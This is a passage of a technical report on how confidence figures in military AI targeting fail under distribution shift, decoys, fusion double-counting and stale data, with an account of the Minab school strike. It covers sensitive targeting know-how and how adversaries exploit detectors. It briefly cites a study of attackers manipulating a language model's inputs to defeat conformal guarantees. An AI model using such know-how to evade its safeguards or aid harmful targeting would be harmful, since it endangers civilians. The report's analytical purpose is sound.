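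The harder problem is finding $q$. In peacetime a developer could label a few hundred new images and count. In wartime the estimate may have to come from images that nobody has labelled. One method, black box shift estimation, starts from the detector's known error rates. If the detector flags 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 10% of civilian ones, and it flags 14% of all vehicles in the new area, then the military share $\pi$ solves

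$$0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi) = 0.14, \qquad \pi = 0.05.$$

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this on wine ratings after altering the share of each class. Without a correction, the coverage of conformal sets fell well short of the target. Correcting with estimated shares brought coverage close to the target, and using the true shares brought it slightly closer. An older method by Saerens and colleagues corrects every output using a guess at the class shares, averages the corrected probabilities to get the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found this method very competitive when they calibrated the network first.

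Both methods assume that each class looks as it did before. If the detector wrongly flags 14% of civilian vehicles in the new area instead of 10%, the equation above gives a military share of almost 10%, about twice the true one. The base rate also differs between streams of images. A drone over a main road and a drone over a suspected launch site will record very different mixes of vehicles, and one figure for the whole theatre would be wrong for both. A staff that knows only that the military share lies between 2% and 10% can still correct the 90% on the screen to somewhere between 16% and 50%.

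Conformal sets avoid this problem if each class has its own threshold, because coverage within each class then holds however the mix of classes changes, as long as the examples in each class look as they did before.

### When vehicles and sensors look different

Researchers often study changes in appearance by damaging images on purpose. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) helped establish this method, using 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at increasing intensities. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) applied it to two detectors for self-driving cars, one using cameras and the other lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The researchers fitted their corrections on clean data, then tested them on clean data and on data with ten kinds of sensor corruption. The figures below are a form of expected calibration error, in percentage points, that counts a detection as correct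 if it matched a real object.

| Correction, fitted separately for each class | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, clean | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic regression with a familiarity score | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Isotonic regression replaces each raw confidence with a value from a curve that is fitted to observed frequencies and never falls as raw confidence rises. The familiarity score measures how closely the network's internal description of an object resembles those from training. Corruption more than doubled the error left by isotonic regression, although the corrected figures remained far better than the raw ones. The familiarity score reduced that error by only 0.2 points. It helped more when the location changed, cutting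 the error from 5.1 to 3.6 for a camera detector trained and calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore.

Isotonic regression may work less well on radar. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tried it on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military and other heavy vehicles, and found little improvement or a loss. This may be because isotonic regression fits a flexible curve, which needs plenty of data, and the version of MSTAR used there has only 3,671 images.

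In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied real-world changes, such as a new hospital scanner or wildlife cameras in new places. They trained 420 models on eight civilian tasks. For single networks, the best remedy was adding unrelated texture images to the calibration set, about one for every ten images already there. This helped even with medical scans, but it often made calibration worse on familiar images. The probable reason is that images belonging to no class raise the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence on all images. Recent methods designed for shifted data were not reliably better.

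Ensembles were also better calibrated than single networks on the shifted images, especially when the researchers applied temperature scaling to each member before averaging. But adding the texture pictures tended to make ensembles worse, so developers can't assume that the two methods will work better together.

A well-calibrated detector can also still miss objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a study in which isotonic regression improved the confidence figures on *Foggy Cityscapes*, a set of street scenes with added fog, but the detector still located objects less well. In a second study it describes, most of a detector's errors on an unfamiliar set of driving images were missed objects. Recalibration cannot reveal a missed vehicle, because the detector draws no box around it and so assigns it no confidence figure.

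An average over the whole image can also hide a local problem. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) tested networks that combine optical and radar images of the ground and found that they tended to be overconfident in cloudy areas, where an analyst most needs a warning.

### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

If the confidence figure can't be right on a new kind of vehicle, the software could at least raise an alarm. The simplest alarm goes off when the highest softmax percentage falls below a threshold. Others use the network's features, the list of numbers that its later layers compute from an image. For each known class $k$, the developer records the average features $\mu_k$ and how they vary together, $\Sigma$. A new image with features $f$ then has a Mahalanobis distance from that class of

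$$d_k = \sqrt{(f-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_k)},$$

which counts a deviation as large if the class seldom varies in that direction. The alarm goes off if the image is too far from every class.

Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, used the MSTAR dataset to test alarms meant to flag unknown vehicles. They trained a network on five of the dataset's ten vehicle types and treated the other five as unknown. They scored the alarms by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unknown vehicle gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen known one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The Mahalanobis alarm scored 0.91 and flagged 80% of the unknown vehicles. When they swapped the known and unknown groups, its score fell to 0.45 and it flagged 9% of the unknowns.

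In both runs the alarm correctly stayed off for about 85% of the known vehicles, so a developer who tested only with known types would have noticed no difference. A plausible cause of the failure is that a network that learns to separate five vehicles keeps the features that separate those five, and a sixth that differs in some other respect may have features similar to theirs. Lee and Kim's own method, which compares the features of pairs of images, raised the share of unknown vehicles that triggered the alarm from 9% to 35%, which still leaves about two in three without an alarm.

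The threshold can fail even when the score is good. With all the training images, the Mahalanobis alarm scored 0.93 but flagged only 9% of the unknown vehicles. This happened because the threshold was set at the most extreme distance seen in training. With a tenth of those images, the same rule flagged every unknown vehicle but also 98% of the known ones. Developers usually tune a threshold with a few unknown examples, but they cannot know in advance which vehicles an enemy will bring. More labelled data help somewhat. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) found that detection of held-out MSTAR vehicles improved significantly with more examples of each known type.

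Tomsett and colleagues' camouflage scenario depends on this kind of alarm. Lee and Kim's results suggest that whether the new paint would trigger it depends heavily on which vehicles the network was trained on.

### What conformal prediction loses and recovers

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured how far coverage can fall when the data shift. They predicted the noise from aerofoils, with intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. On test data similar to the training data, the intervals did so 90.2% of the time. When the researchers drew the test cases unevenly, so that some conditions became more common, coverage fell to 82.2% and the rate of misses nearly doubled.

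Their remedy gives each labelled example a weight, $w(x) = P_{\text{new}}(x)/P_{\text{old}}(x)$, so that examples typical of the new setting count for more when the method picks its threshold. Coverage returned to 90.8%. The researchers had created the shift themselves, however, and knew the weights exactly. Weighting also uses up data. A common rule of thumb for how many examples remain in effect is

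$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If 90 of 100 labelled images show open ground and 10 show forest, but nine in ten images in the operation will show forest, each forest image gets a weight of 9 and each open-ground image a weight of 0.11. The effective sample size $\hat n$ is then about 12. If none of the labelled images showed forest, weighting could not correct for the difference.

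The weights assume that a given image still indicates the same thing as before. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, allowed the inputs and their relationship with outcomes to change together. An extra adjustment to the model's predictions made the intervals about 30% shorter in a simulation that matched its assumptions. In other simulations the adjustment caused substantial losses of coverage, and on real data it did not consistently help. Barber and colleagues proved in 2023 that there is a limit on how far coverage can fall, even when nobody can specify the shift. But as *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains, that limit depends on how much the new data differ from the old, which an army in a new theatre would not know.

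Adaptive conformal inference needs no description of the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the working miss rate $\alpha_t$ after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the step size. With a target of 10%, a miss makes the next set more cautious, and nine successes undo the change. In the long run the share of misses approaches 10% however the data change. On share prices, the method kept its coverage near the target through periods when the ordinary version's coverage was far from it.

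The price is that somebody must supply the true answer after every prediction. Gibbs and Candès used $\gamma = 0.005$. Their worst-case bound then puts the observed miss rate within one percentage point of the target after

$$T = \frac{0.9 + 0.005}{0.005 \times 0.01} = 18{,}100$$

outcomes. A headquarters that confirmed 50 identifications a day would need almost a year. A step ten times larger cuts the number to 1,900, but the sets then swing between too large and too small.

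A system may have the right overall miss rate even if all its misses fall on unfamiliar inputs. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, describe a model that has memorised 90% of the inputs it will meet and learned nothing that applies to the rest. Its prediction sets can still reach 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of them contain the correct label.

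### When the enemy changes what a sign means

Suppose a detector marks 100 vehicles as launchers at 95% confidence, and 95 of them are. The enemy then puts out three dummies for every real launcher, all identical to it from the air. The detector now marks 385 vehicles, still showing 95% confidence, but only 95 of them, or about 25%, are launchers.

None of the defences above helps here. The alarm for unfamiliar inputs stays off, because a good dummy looks like the launchers in the training data. Estimating the new base rate from unlabelled images makes the problem worse. The detector flags more vehicles than before, so the method raises its estimate of how common launchers are, which raises the confidence further.

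Camouflage can exploit the same weakness in the other direction, by making a launcher look so much like a civilian truck that the model labels it "truck" with high confidence. Manipulated inputs are images or signals that someone has altered, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model misclassify them.

Unlike fog, an enemy can search for a model's weak points. A calibrated detector is wrong on 5% of the labels it marks at 95% confidence, but that rate is an average over inputs that arrive by chance. An opponent who works out which vehicles, poses or patterns cause the errors can present them repeatedly. High-confidence errors are the most useful to the enemy because an operator has the least reason to check them.

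*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows why reweighting cannot solve this. It studies a language model that answers questions under pressure from an attacker's messages. Weighted conformal prediction requires an estimate of how common each kind of input is in the new setting. But the attacker can see any estimate the defender makes and then change the messages, so there is no fixed setting to estimate, however much data the defender collects. The same problem arises with an army that can watch which of its dummies draw fire.

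### Recalibrating during a campaign

Fresh labelled images from the theatre would restore much of the reliability that confidence figures lose in new terrain. Zhou and colleagues propose a way to make better use of a small number of labelled examples. They leave the old model unchanged and train a second, simpler model to predict where the old one will be wrong. They then enlarge the conformal sets for inputs where the second model predicts errors. In their tests, this gave much better coverage on the harder inputs. However, their guarantee requires labelled examples that are representative of the new setting, and these are rarely available in war.

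Confidence figures fail partly because the information needed to check them arrives late. A unit may not learn what a vehicle was until it reaches the wreck, and by then the enemy may have changed its paint or decoys.

The records may also be wrong in a consistent direction. Suppose a unit strikes 100 vehicles that the system labelled as launchers with 90% confidence. Of these, 60 were launchers and 40 were dummies. If analysts looking at the wreckage from above recognise only half of the dummies, they record 80 correct labels. A developer would then lower the 90% to 80%, but the correct figure is 60%.

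Usually, nobody checks the vehicles that the system labelled harmless either. Launchers among them never enter the records, so a rising miss rate can go unnoticed. Checking a random sample of all vehicles, including supposed trucks, would expose the problem but take reconnaissance flights away from more urgent work.

Some methods avoid the need for new labels by treating the model's own answers as the truth. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) recovered part of the lost coverage this way, but with larger prediction sets. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in new settings, warns that once calibration has failed, confident answers may be wrong, and learning from them multiplies the errors. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) found that existing corrections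 for unlabelled settings overestimate the model's accuracy there, and proposes estimating that accuracy from the new data first. If a model mistakes dummies for launchers, treating its answers as the truth would confirm the mistake.

Few of the remedies have faced anything like military data.

| Remedy | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|
| Correction for new class frequencies (Podkopaev and Ramdas) | Simulated data and wine ratings |
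| Recalibration with a familiarity score (*Query2Uncertainty*) | Driving scenes |
| Unrelated images and ensembles (Roschewitz and colleagues) | Eight civilian image tasks |
| Weighted conformal prediction (Tibshirani and colleagues) | Aerofoil noise |
| Adaptive conformal inference (Gibbs and Candès) | Share prices, among other data |
| The model's own answers as labels (Siahkali and colleagues) | Handwritten digits and small photographs |
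| Alarms for unfamiliar inputs (Lee and Kim) | MSTAR radar images |

Only the alarms and isotonic regression, which gave disappointing results, were tested on MSTAR. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (2022) tested ways of rejecting unknown targets on DSIAC, another target-recognition collection. MSTAR is an easy test. Lee and Kim describe its images as meticulously crafted and note that near-perfect results on them do not carry over to real use. In their experiments, the radar's viewing angle differed by only one to three degrees between training and testing, and no opponent was adapting to the system.

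## Combining uncertain reports and keeping track of their age and origin

Information about a vehicle on a shared map often comes from several sources, such as drone video, a radar track, and a written report from an allied headquarters. Fusion software assesses whether these reports concern the same vehicle and, if so, merges them into one entry. The merged entry can show a confidence figure that the evidence does not support, even if every source is well calibrated.

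### From several reports to one entry

The software keeps a running estimate, called a track, of each object's position, movement and identity. When a report arrives, the software predicts where every tracked object should be by then. If the reported position is close enough to one of those predictions, given the likely errors in both, it attaches the report to that track and updates the track. Otherwise it starts a new track.

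Engineers call this matching step data association, and it can go wrong. The identification supervisor on the Vincennes made an association error by attaching a military code to an airliner's track. Doubt about the match also reduces what a report is worth. Take a track that is equally likely to be a launcher or a truck, and a report that gives "launcher" a 90% chance. If there is a 20% chance that the report belongs to some other vehicle, and so reveals nothing about this one, the track's chance of being a launcher is

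$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82.$$

Software that treats the match as certain will show 90%.

Small doubts add up along a chain. For a mark on the map to be right, the detector must have found a real object, located it correctly and labelled it correctly, the software must have matched it to the right track, and the information must still be current. If each of these five steps is 95% reliable and their errors are independent, all five are right only

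$$0.95^5 \approx 77\%$$

of the time. Without independence the figure could be anywhere from 75%, if the errors never coincide, to 95%, if they always do. An operator who sees only the classifier's 95% sees the reliability of one step.

### Counting one image twice

Reports that support each other should raise confidence, but only as far as they contain separate evidence. For example, a drone might photograph a vehicle that, before the image is read, is equally likely to be a launcher or not. A national system reads the image and reports a 90% chance of a launcher, which is odds of 9 to 1. A coalition partner receives the image and also reports 90%. Headquarters now has reports from two countries, both based on the same image.

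Bayesian fusion, the standard way to combine them, starts from the odds before any report and multiplies by a factor for each one. With $L$ for "launcher" and $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the reports,

$$\frac{P(L \mid r_1, r_2)}{P(\text{not } L \mid r_1, r_2)} = \frac{P(L)}{P(\text{not } L)} \times \frac{P(r_1 \mid L)}{P(r_1 \mid \text{not } L)} \times \frac{P(r_2 \mid r_1, L)}{P(r_2 \mid r_1, \text{not } L)}.$$

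Each factor is the probability of the report if the vehicle is a launcher, divided by the probability of the same report if it is not. Two separate observations with unrelated errors would each contribute a factor of 9, making the odds 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%.

But the partner's report only repeats what the image showed. Once the first report exists, the second would arrive whether or not the vehicle was a launcher, so its factor is 1. The odds stay at 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. Software that treats the two reports as independent lowers the apparent chance of error from one in ten to about one in eighty without any new evidence.

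Many real cases lie in between. A partner's analyst who examines the image might catch a misreading by the software, but could not recover detail that the camera never captured. If this second look raised the odds by a factor of 2, they would be 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%. Bayesian fusion needs this factor to give the right answer, but usually nobody can supply it.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists common reasons why streams of measurements are not independent. The streams may reuse the same map or prior (the probability assumed before any report), or one may already include measurements from the other. Treating such streams as independent generally makes the combined result overconfident.

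A reused prior can also push the result the other way. In an area where one vehicle in twenty is military, the starting odds are 1 to 19. If two separate sensors each produce evidence that multiplies the odds by 9, the correct combined odds are 81 to 19, or a probability of 81%. But if each sensor's software has already applied the prior, each sends headquarters a probability of 32%. Multiplying the odds from those two reports gives a probability of 18%, which is lower than either report even though both sensors found evidence for "military". Headquarters would have to divide out one copy of the prior, and to do that it must know which prior each source used.

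The errors grow when headquarters pass estimates back and forth. *State Estimation* (2026) describes two connected systems that take turns sending each other their estimates. The receiver merges each one with its own estimate as if the two were unrelated, which the book calls circular reasoning. Suppose two headquarters have each measured a launcher's position independently, with a typical error of 10 metres. The first message gives the receiver a second measurement, which reduces its typical error to 7.1 metres. The reply also gives the first sender a second measurement, but mixed with the sender's own. The sender's actual error falls to about 7.5 metres, while its stated error falls to 5.8. From the third message on, the messages contain no new measurements, but each one reduces the stated error further. After ten messages the stated error is 0.8 metres, while the actual error is still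 about 7.

### Merging positions when the overlap is unknown

Covariance intersection is a way of merging two estimates without knowing how far their errors are related. Each source supplies an estimate $\hat x$ and a covariance matrix $P$, which records how large its errors are in each direction and how they go together. The inverse $P^{-1}$ acts as a measure of information. If the errors were independent, the software would add the two amounts of information in full. Covariance intersection gives them weights that total one:

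$$P^{-1} = \omega P_A^{-1} + (1-\omega) P_B^{-1}, \qquad \hat x = P\left(\omega P_A^{-1} \hat x_A + (1-\omega) P_B^{-1} \hat x_B\right).$$

The software chooses $\omega$, between 0 and 1, to minimize the merged estimate's error. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which two estimates of a single quantity each have a variance (average squared error) of 1. If their errors were independent, merging them would halve the variance. Covariance intersection leaves it at 1, because the second estimate might be a copy of the first.

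The method is more useful when sources are good at different things. One sensor might locate a vehicle to within 10 metres east to west but only 100 metres north to south, and another might do the reverse. Covariance intersection then gives an error of about 14 metres in both directions. That is far better overall than either sensor alone, though not as good as the 10 metres that would be justified if the sensors' errors were independent.

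The stated error is guaranteed not to be smaller than the true one, provided that each source did not understate its own error, but the combined estimate is less precise. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) found this bound on the error very conservative in a worked example, and proposes instead to make the best estimate under the worst correlation that the two sources could have.

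Developers can recover some of the lost precision if they know part of the overlap. Split covariance intersection, which *State Estimation* also covers, divides each source's error into a part known to be independent and a part that the sources may share, such as an error in a common map. It makes a conservative allowance only for the shared part. The table shows the estimated error from each method after merging two position fixes that each have a typical error of 10 metres. The results for the split method assume that the true overlap is known.

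| Share of the error variance common to both fixes | Actual error after averaging | Stated if treated as independent | Stated by covariance intersection | Stated by the split version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 m | 7.1 m | 10 m | 7.1 m |
| Half | 8.7 m | 7.1 m | 10 m | 8.7 m |
| All | 10 m | 7.1 m | 10 m | 10 m |

The same cautious approach works for labels. It raises each source's odds to a power, with the powers adding up to one, and multiplies the results. Two reports at 9 to 1, weighted equally, then give $9^{1/2} \times 9^{1/2} = 9$, or a probability of 90%. That is correct when both reports come from the copied drone image, but too low when they come from two separate images.

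*Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends that systems avoid the problem where possible by exchanging only the new information in each measurement, not their whole merged estimate. It also recommends continually checking new measurements against the stated error. If a track's stated error is 0.8 metres but precise new fixes keep landing 7 metres away, the software has failed to account for a shared source, a timing error or something similar. This check requires new measurements, so it cannot be used for a parked launcher that nobody measures again.

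### Keeping ignorance separate from probability

A merged figure of 90% might summarise a hundred sightings or a handful. Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, keeps the two cases apart. An opinion about whether a vehicle is a launcher consists of belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and ignorance $u$, which add up to one. It also has a base rate $a$, the probability to use when there is no evidence. The resulting probability is

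$$P = b + a\,u.$$

With $r$ pieces of evidence for "launcher" and $s$ against,

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

With a base rate of 50%, eight pieces of evidence in favour and none against give a belief of 0.8, an ignorance of 0.2 and a probability of 90%. A much larger body of evidence can give the same probability with far less ignorance, as in evidential learning.

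Separating belief from ignorance helps when headquarters only half trusts a source. If it discounts the opinion based on eight pieces of evidence by half, belief falls to 0.4 and ignorance rises to 0.6, so the probability falls to 70%. The discount turns belief into ignorance and does not count as evidence that the vehicle is harmless.

Combining opinions still requires deciding whether the sources overlap. When sources are separate, subjective logic adds up their evidence, so two opinions with eight pieces of evidence each make sixteen, and the probability rises from 90% to 94%. When sources saw the same thing, it averages the evidence, and the probability stays at 90%. The 94% is lower than the Bayesian 98.8% because subjective logic adds each report to a count of similar cases, while Bayesian fusion treats it as new evidence about this one vehicle. If a system mixed the two kinds of figure,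 neither would have a consistent meaning.

Adding evidence can also hide a disagreement between sources. If one source has eight pieces of evidence for "launcher" and another has eight against, the sum gives a probability of 50% with an ignorance of just 0.11. An operator would see a well-supported even chance, although one of the sources is probably badly wrong and reading both reports might show which.

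The counts must also mean the same thing in every system, but counts from evidential networks depend on $\lambda$, which the developer sets. By Shen and colleagues' formula, a partner's network with $\lambda = 0.01$ would have more than twelve times as much weight in the sum as a network with $\lambda = 1/8$, even if both were trained on the same data.

### What a classifier's score leaves out

All of these methods work better when the software has a record of each report's provenance, meaning where the information came from, when, and how it was processed. For a label on a map, a useful record would include the original image, the time it was taken, the model that analyzed it and any earlier reports that contributed to the label. If two reports list the same image number, the software can count the image once. A partner that wants to protect a source may remove these details, and headquarters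 then has to use a method such as covariance intersection.

Provenance also shows how old the evidence is. A classifier's score applies to the scene at the time of the image. A model that labels a building in a 2013 image as part of a naval base, with 95% confidence, may be perfectly calibrated and right about 2013, but the image cannot show whether the building is still part of the base.

A rough correction multiplies the original probability by the chance that nothing has changed. If sites of this kind change use at a rate $c$ per year, then after $t$ years

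$$P(\text{label right now}) \approx P(\text{label right then}) \times (1-c)^t.$$

A label that had a 95% chance of being right when it was assigned has about a 70% chance of being right ten years later, assuming an invented change rate of 3% a year. Reported positions of mobile targets become outdated much faster. If half of the launchers still in place leave every six hours, a launcher has about a 6% chance of still being at a position reported a day ago.

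The rate is hard to estimate, and an average over many sites can't replace a new image of this one. Even a crude correction requires the date of the original observation. If the software stamps a merged entry with the date of the last edit, a ten-year-old label looks current. A reviewer can cause the same error by rereading the old entry without new imagery and marking it as recently checked.

### The Minab school strike

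On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during morning lessons. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, in a building that had once belonged to the base. Satellite images described in CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* show that the school and the base shared one compound in 2013. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Images from December 2025 show dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school also had its own website.

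Counts of the dead differ. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156, including 120 children. Just Security's legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails*, puts the number at 165 or more. In a letter to the defense secretary on 8 October, members of the US House of Representatives cited a reported figure of 175, also including 120 children. Iranian state media counted 182 dead, 168 children and 14 adults.

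#### Official statements

The Pentagon has published no findings. In an October letter (Office of Rep. Crow, 2026), House members quoted its reply to an earlier letter of theirs. The reply confirmed only that Central Command had opened an investigation under an officer from outside its chain of command and would share the results with Congress. The members wrote that the department had still not publicly acknowledged responsibility. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the findings remained unreleased. In July President Trump said that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have led to the strike, but he doubted that a conclusive report was possible.

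A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck, so a lack of early evidence does not explain the delay. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April. One US official attributed the wait since then to failures that went back years and needed further examination. Cohen's other sources said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid mistakes.

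#### What unnamed sources have described

The detailed account of the error comes from anonymous sources. In March, two people who had heard the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. The Washington Post (2026) also reported a probable intelligence error on the target list.

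The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a later investigation by the Los Angeles Times. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, using a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

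In July, three sources described a different failure to CNN. They said senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential targets was badly out of date, and two of them attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts to re-verify old intelligence were part of the platform staff used to develop targets. The article relies on CNN's sources, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence about the warnings.

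Press reports seem to conflict on whether there was reason to doubt the target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. If CNN's July sources are right, the age of the information was a reason for doubt. Both accounts could be true if the warnings reached senior commanders but not the reviewers, or if the reviewers saw the warnings but had no newer picture. Only the unpublished inquiry is likely to settle this.

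#### What is known about AI's role

US forces used AI to help choose targets during the campaign. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said they relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Published evidence neither shows nor rules out that an AI model selected the school, labelled it as military or failed to notice that it was a school. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, but the reply quoted in the October letter does not address the question.

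Anonymous accounts differ on whether AI was to blame. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were at fault. Just Security notes that officials have called an AI error unlikely, and Semafor's sources blamed people. O'Connor, drawing on other outlets' reports, lists over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence and ignored warnings. The accounts also differ on what the language model Claude did within Maven. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times reported that it helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

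Just Security suggests that Maven or a similar tool may have taken in the old classification at Minab without checking it, making it look better supported than it was. This is a hypothesis, but the mechanism is plausible because a fusion system that draws on a target database will reproduce its errors unless something else in the system contradicts them. Old data can also cause such a strike without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had relied on an outdated map.

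### Getting a warning to the person who decides

If the anonymous accounts are right, either of two sources of information could have prevented the strike. The analyst's note was about this particular site, but it never reached the database. The alerts were in the system where staff prepared targets, but the reports describe them as being about the age of the data, and commanders went ahead anyway. A warning therefore has to be stored with the entry it concerns, stay with that entry when another system copies or merges it, and lead someone to check before acting.

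Software can store the age and origin of each report and carry them forward with it. When an analyst corrects a source, the software must also update or at least flag every entry derived from that source. A provenance record makes this possible by listing what each entry came from. The record would not have helped at Minab if the commanders had seen the flag and decided they had no time for it, as they reportedly did with the alerts.

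A more specific warning might be harder to dismiss. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare target entries with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Suppose a list has 1,000 old entries, of which 20 have changed from military to civilian use. An alert based on age flags all 1,000 without showing which to check first. A comparison that catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest leaves 65 entries to examine, about a quarter of which have changed. It would miss the other four changed sites, so the system would still need to show the age of the data beside unflagged entries.

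## Uncertainty in AI-generated plans and language-model answers

A confidence figure for a plan needs more explaining than one for a vehicle label, because a plan is harder to mark right or wrong. An analyst can check a label by finding out what the vehicle was.

### What 70% can mean for a plan

Suppose planning software proposes sending two aircraft to destroy a launcher at the edge of a village, and shows the plan as "70% confident". The figure could be the chance that the plan is feasible, meaning that the aircraft have enough fuel, the weapon works in the forecast weather and the tanker arrives on time. It could be the chance that the plan meets the commander's intent, which includes sparing the village. Or it could be the chance that the strike destroys the launcher, provided the enemy behaves as the planners assumed. A plan to destroy the whole village would be feasible and would probably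 destroy the launcher, but it would go against the commander's intent.

In the vignette by McDowell and colleagues, the major compares two plans by their expected success rate, but one would achieve only part of the mission, so the comparison means little until somebody decides whether that counts as success. The other plan's rate rises within minutes, once a neighbouring unit starts getting messages through to a battalion that jamming has cut off. The earlier, lower rate reflected doubt about whether those messages would arrive, which the major could not have learned from the number alone.

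Software estimates whether a plan is feasible by checking it against rules about factors such as fuel, range and timing. The arithmetic is reliable if the inputs are, and most of the uncertainty comes from missing rules. For example, a checker with no rule about cloud will approve a heat-seeking weapon on an overcast day, even though cloud can block the weapon's seeker.

Whether a plan meets the commander's intent is a matter of judgment. A tool can only predict what a commander or a panel of officers would accept, and officers on such panels disagree. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), four trained military planners checked the same 190 points in planning documents written by language models and split two against two on 26 of them. Their overall agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A 70% probability that a plan meets the intent might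 therefore mean only that seven in ten officers would approve it.

### Simulation and the errors that every run shares

To estimate the chance of success, developers usually simulate the plan many times with some random variation and count how often it works. If it works in a share $\hat p$ of $n$ runs, the typical error from chance alone is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

With 9,000 successes in 10,000 runs, the estimate is 90% and the typical error is 0.3 percentage points. That precision applies to the simulated war. The real chance of success depends on what the enemy does:

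$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_e P(e)\,P(\text{success} \mid e),$$

where $e$ runs over the enemy's possible actions. Suppose every run assumed that the enemy would defend the bridges, but there is a 40% chance that it will instead cover the far bank with artillery, in which case the plan works only 20% of the time. The real figure is then $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 62\%$. A million more runs would pin down the 90% more exactly and bring it no closer to 62%.

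Planners can expose the assumption by simulating each enemy action separately and showing both results, 90% and 20%. McDowell and colleagues want future software to allow for enemy courses of action in this way. Combining the results into one number still requires guessing how likely each action is, and the opponent may change course on seeing the plan unfold. The combined number also leaves out any action that nobody thought of.

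An early planning tool from the US Army's research laboratory shows how little repeated runs can add. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave a language model a mission, a terrain description, a list of forces and extracts from military doctrine. The model produced courses of action within seconds, and the researchers tested them in a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*. The friendly force had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective. The game's built-in AI controlled the enemy, whose ground units moved to fixed positions and fired at whatever came within range.

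For each version of the tool, the researchers simulated five plans ten times each. The game is mostly deterministic, so they attributed the spread in the 50 results to differences between the plans. The ten runs of a plan gave nearly the same result, and none tested it against an enemy that adapts. The researchers said future simulations should model an enemy commander's intentions.

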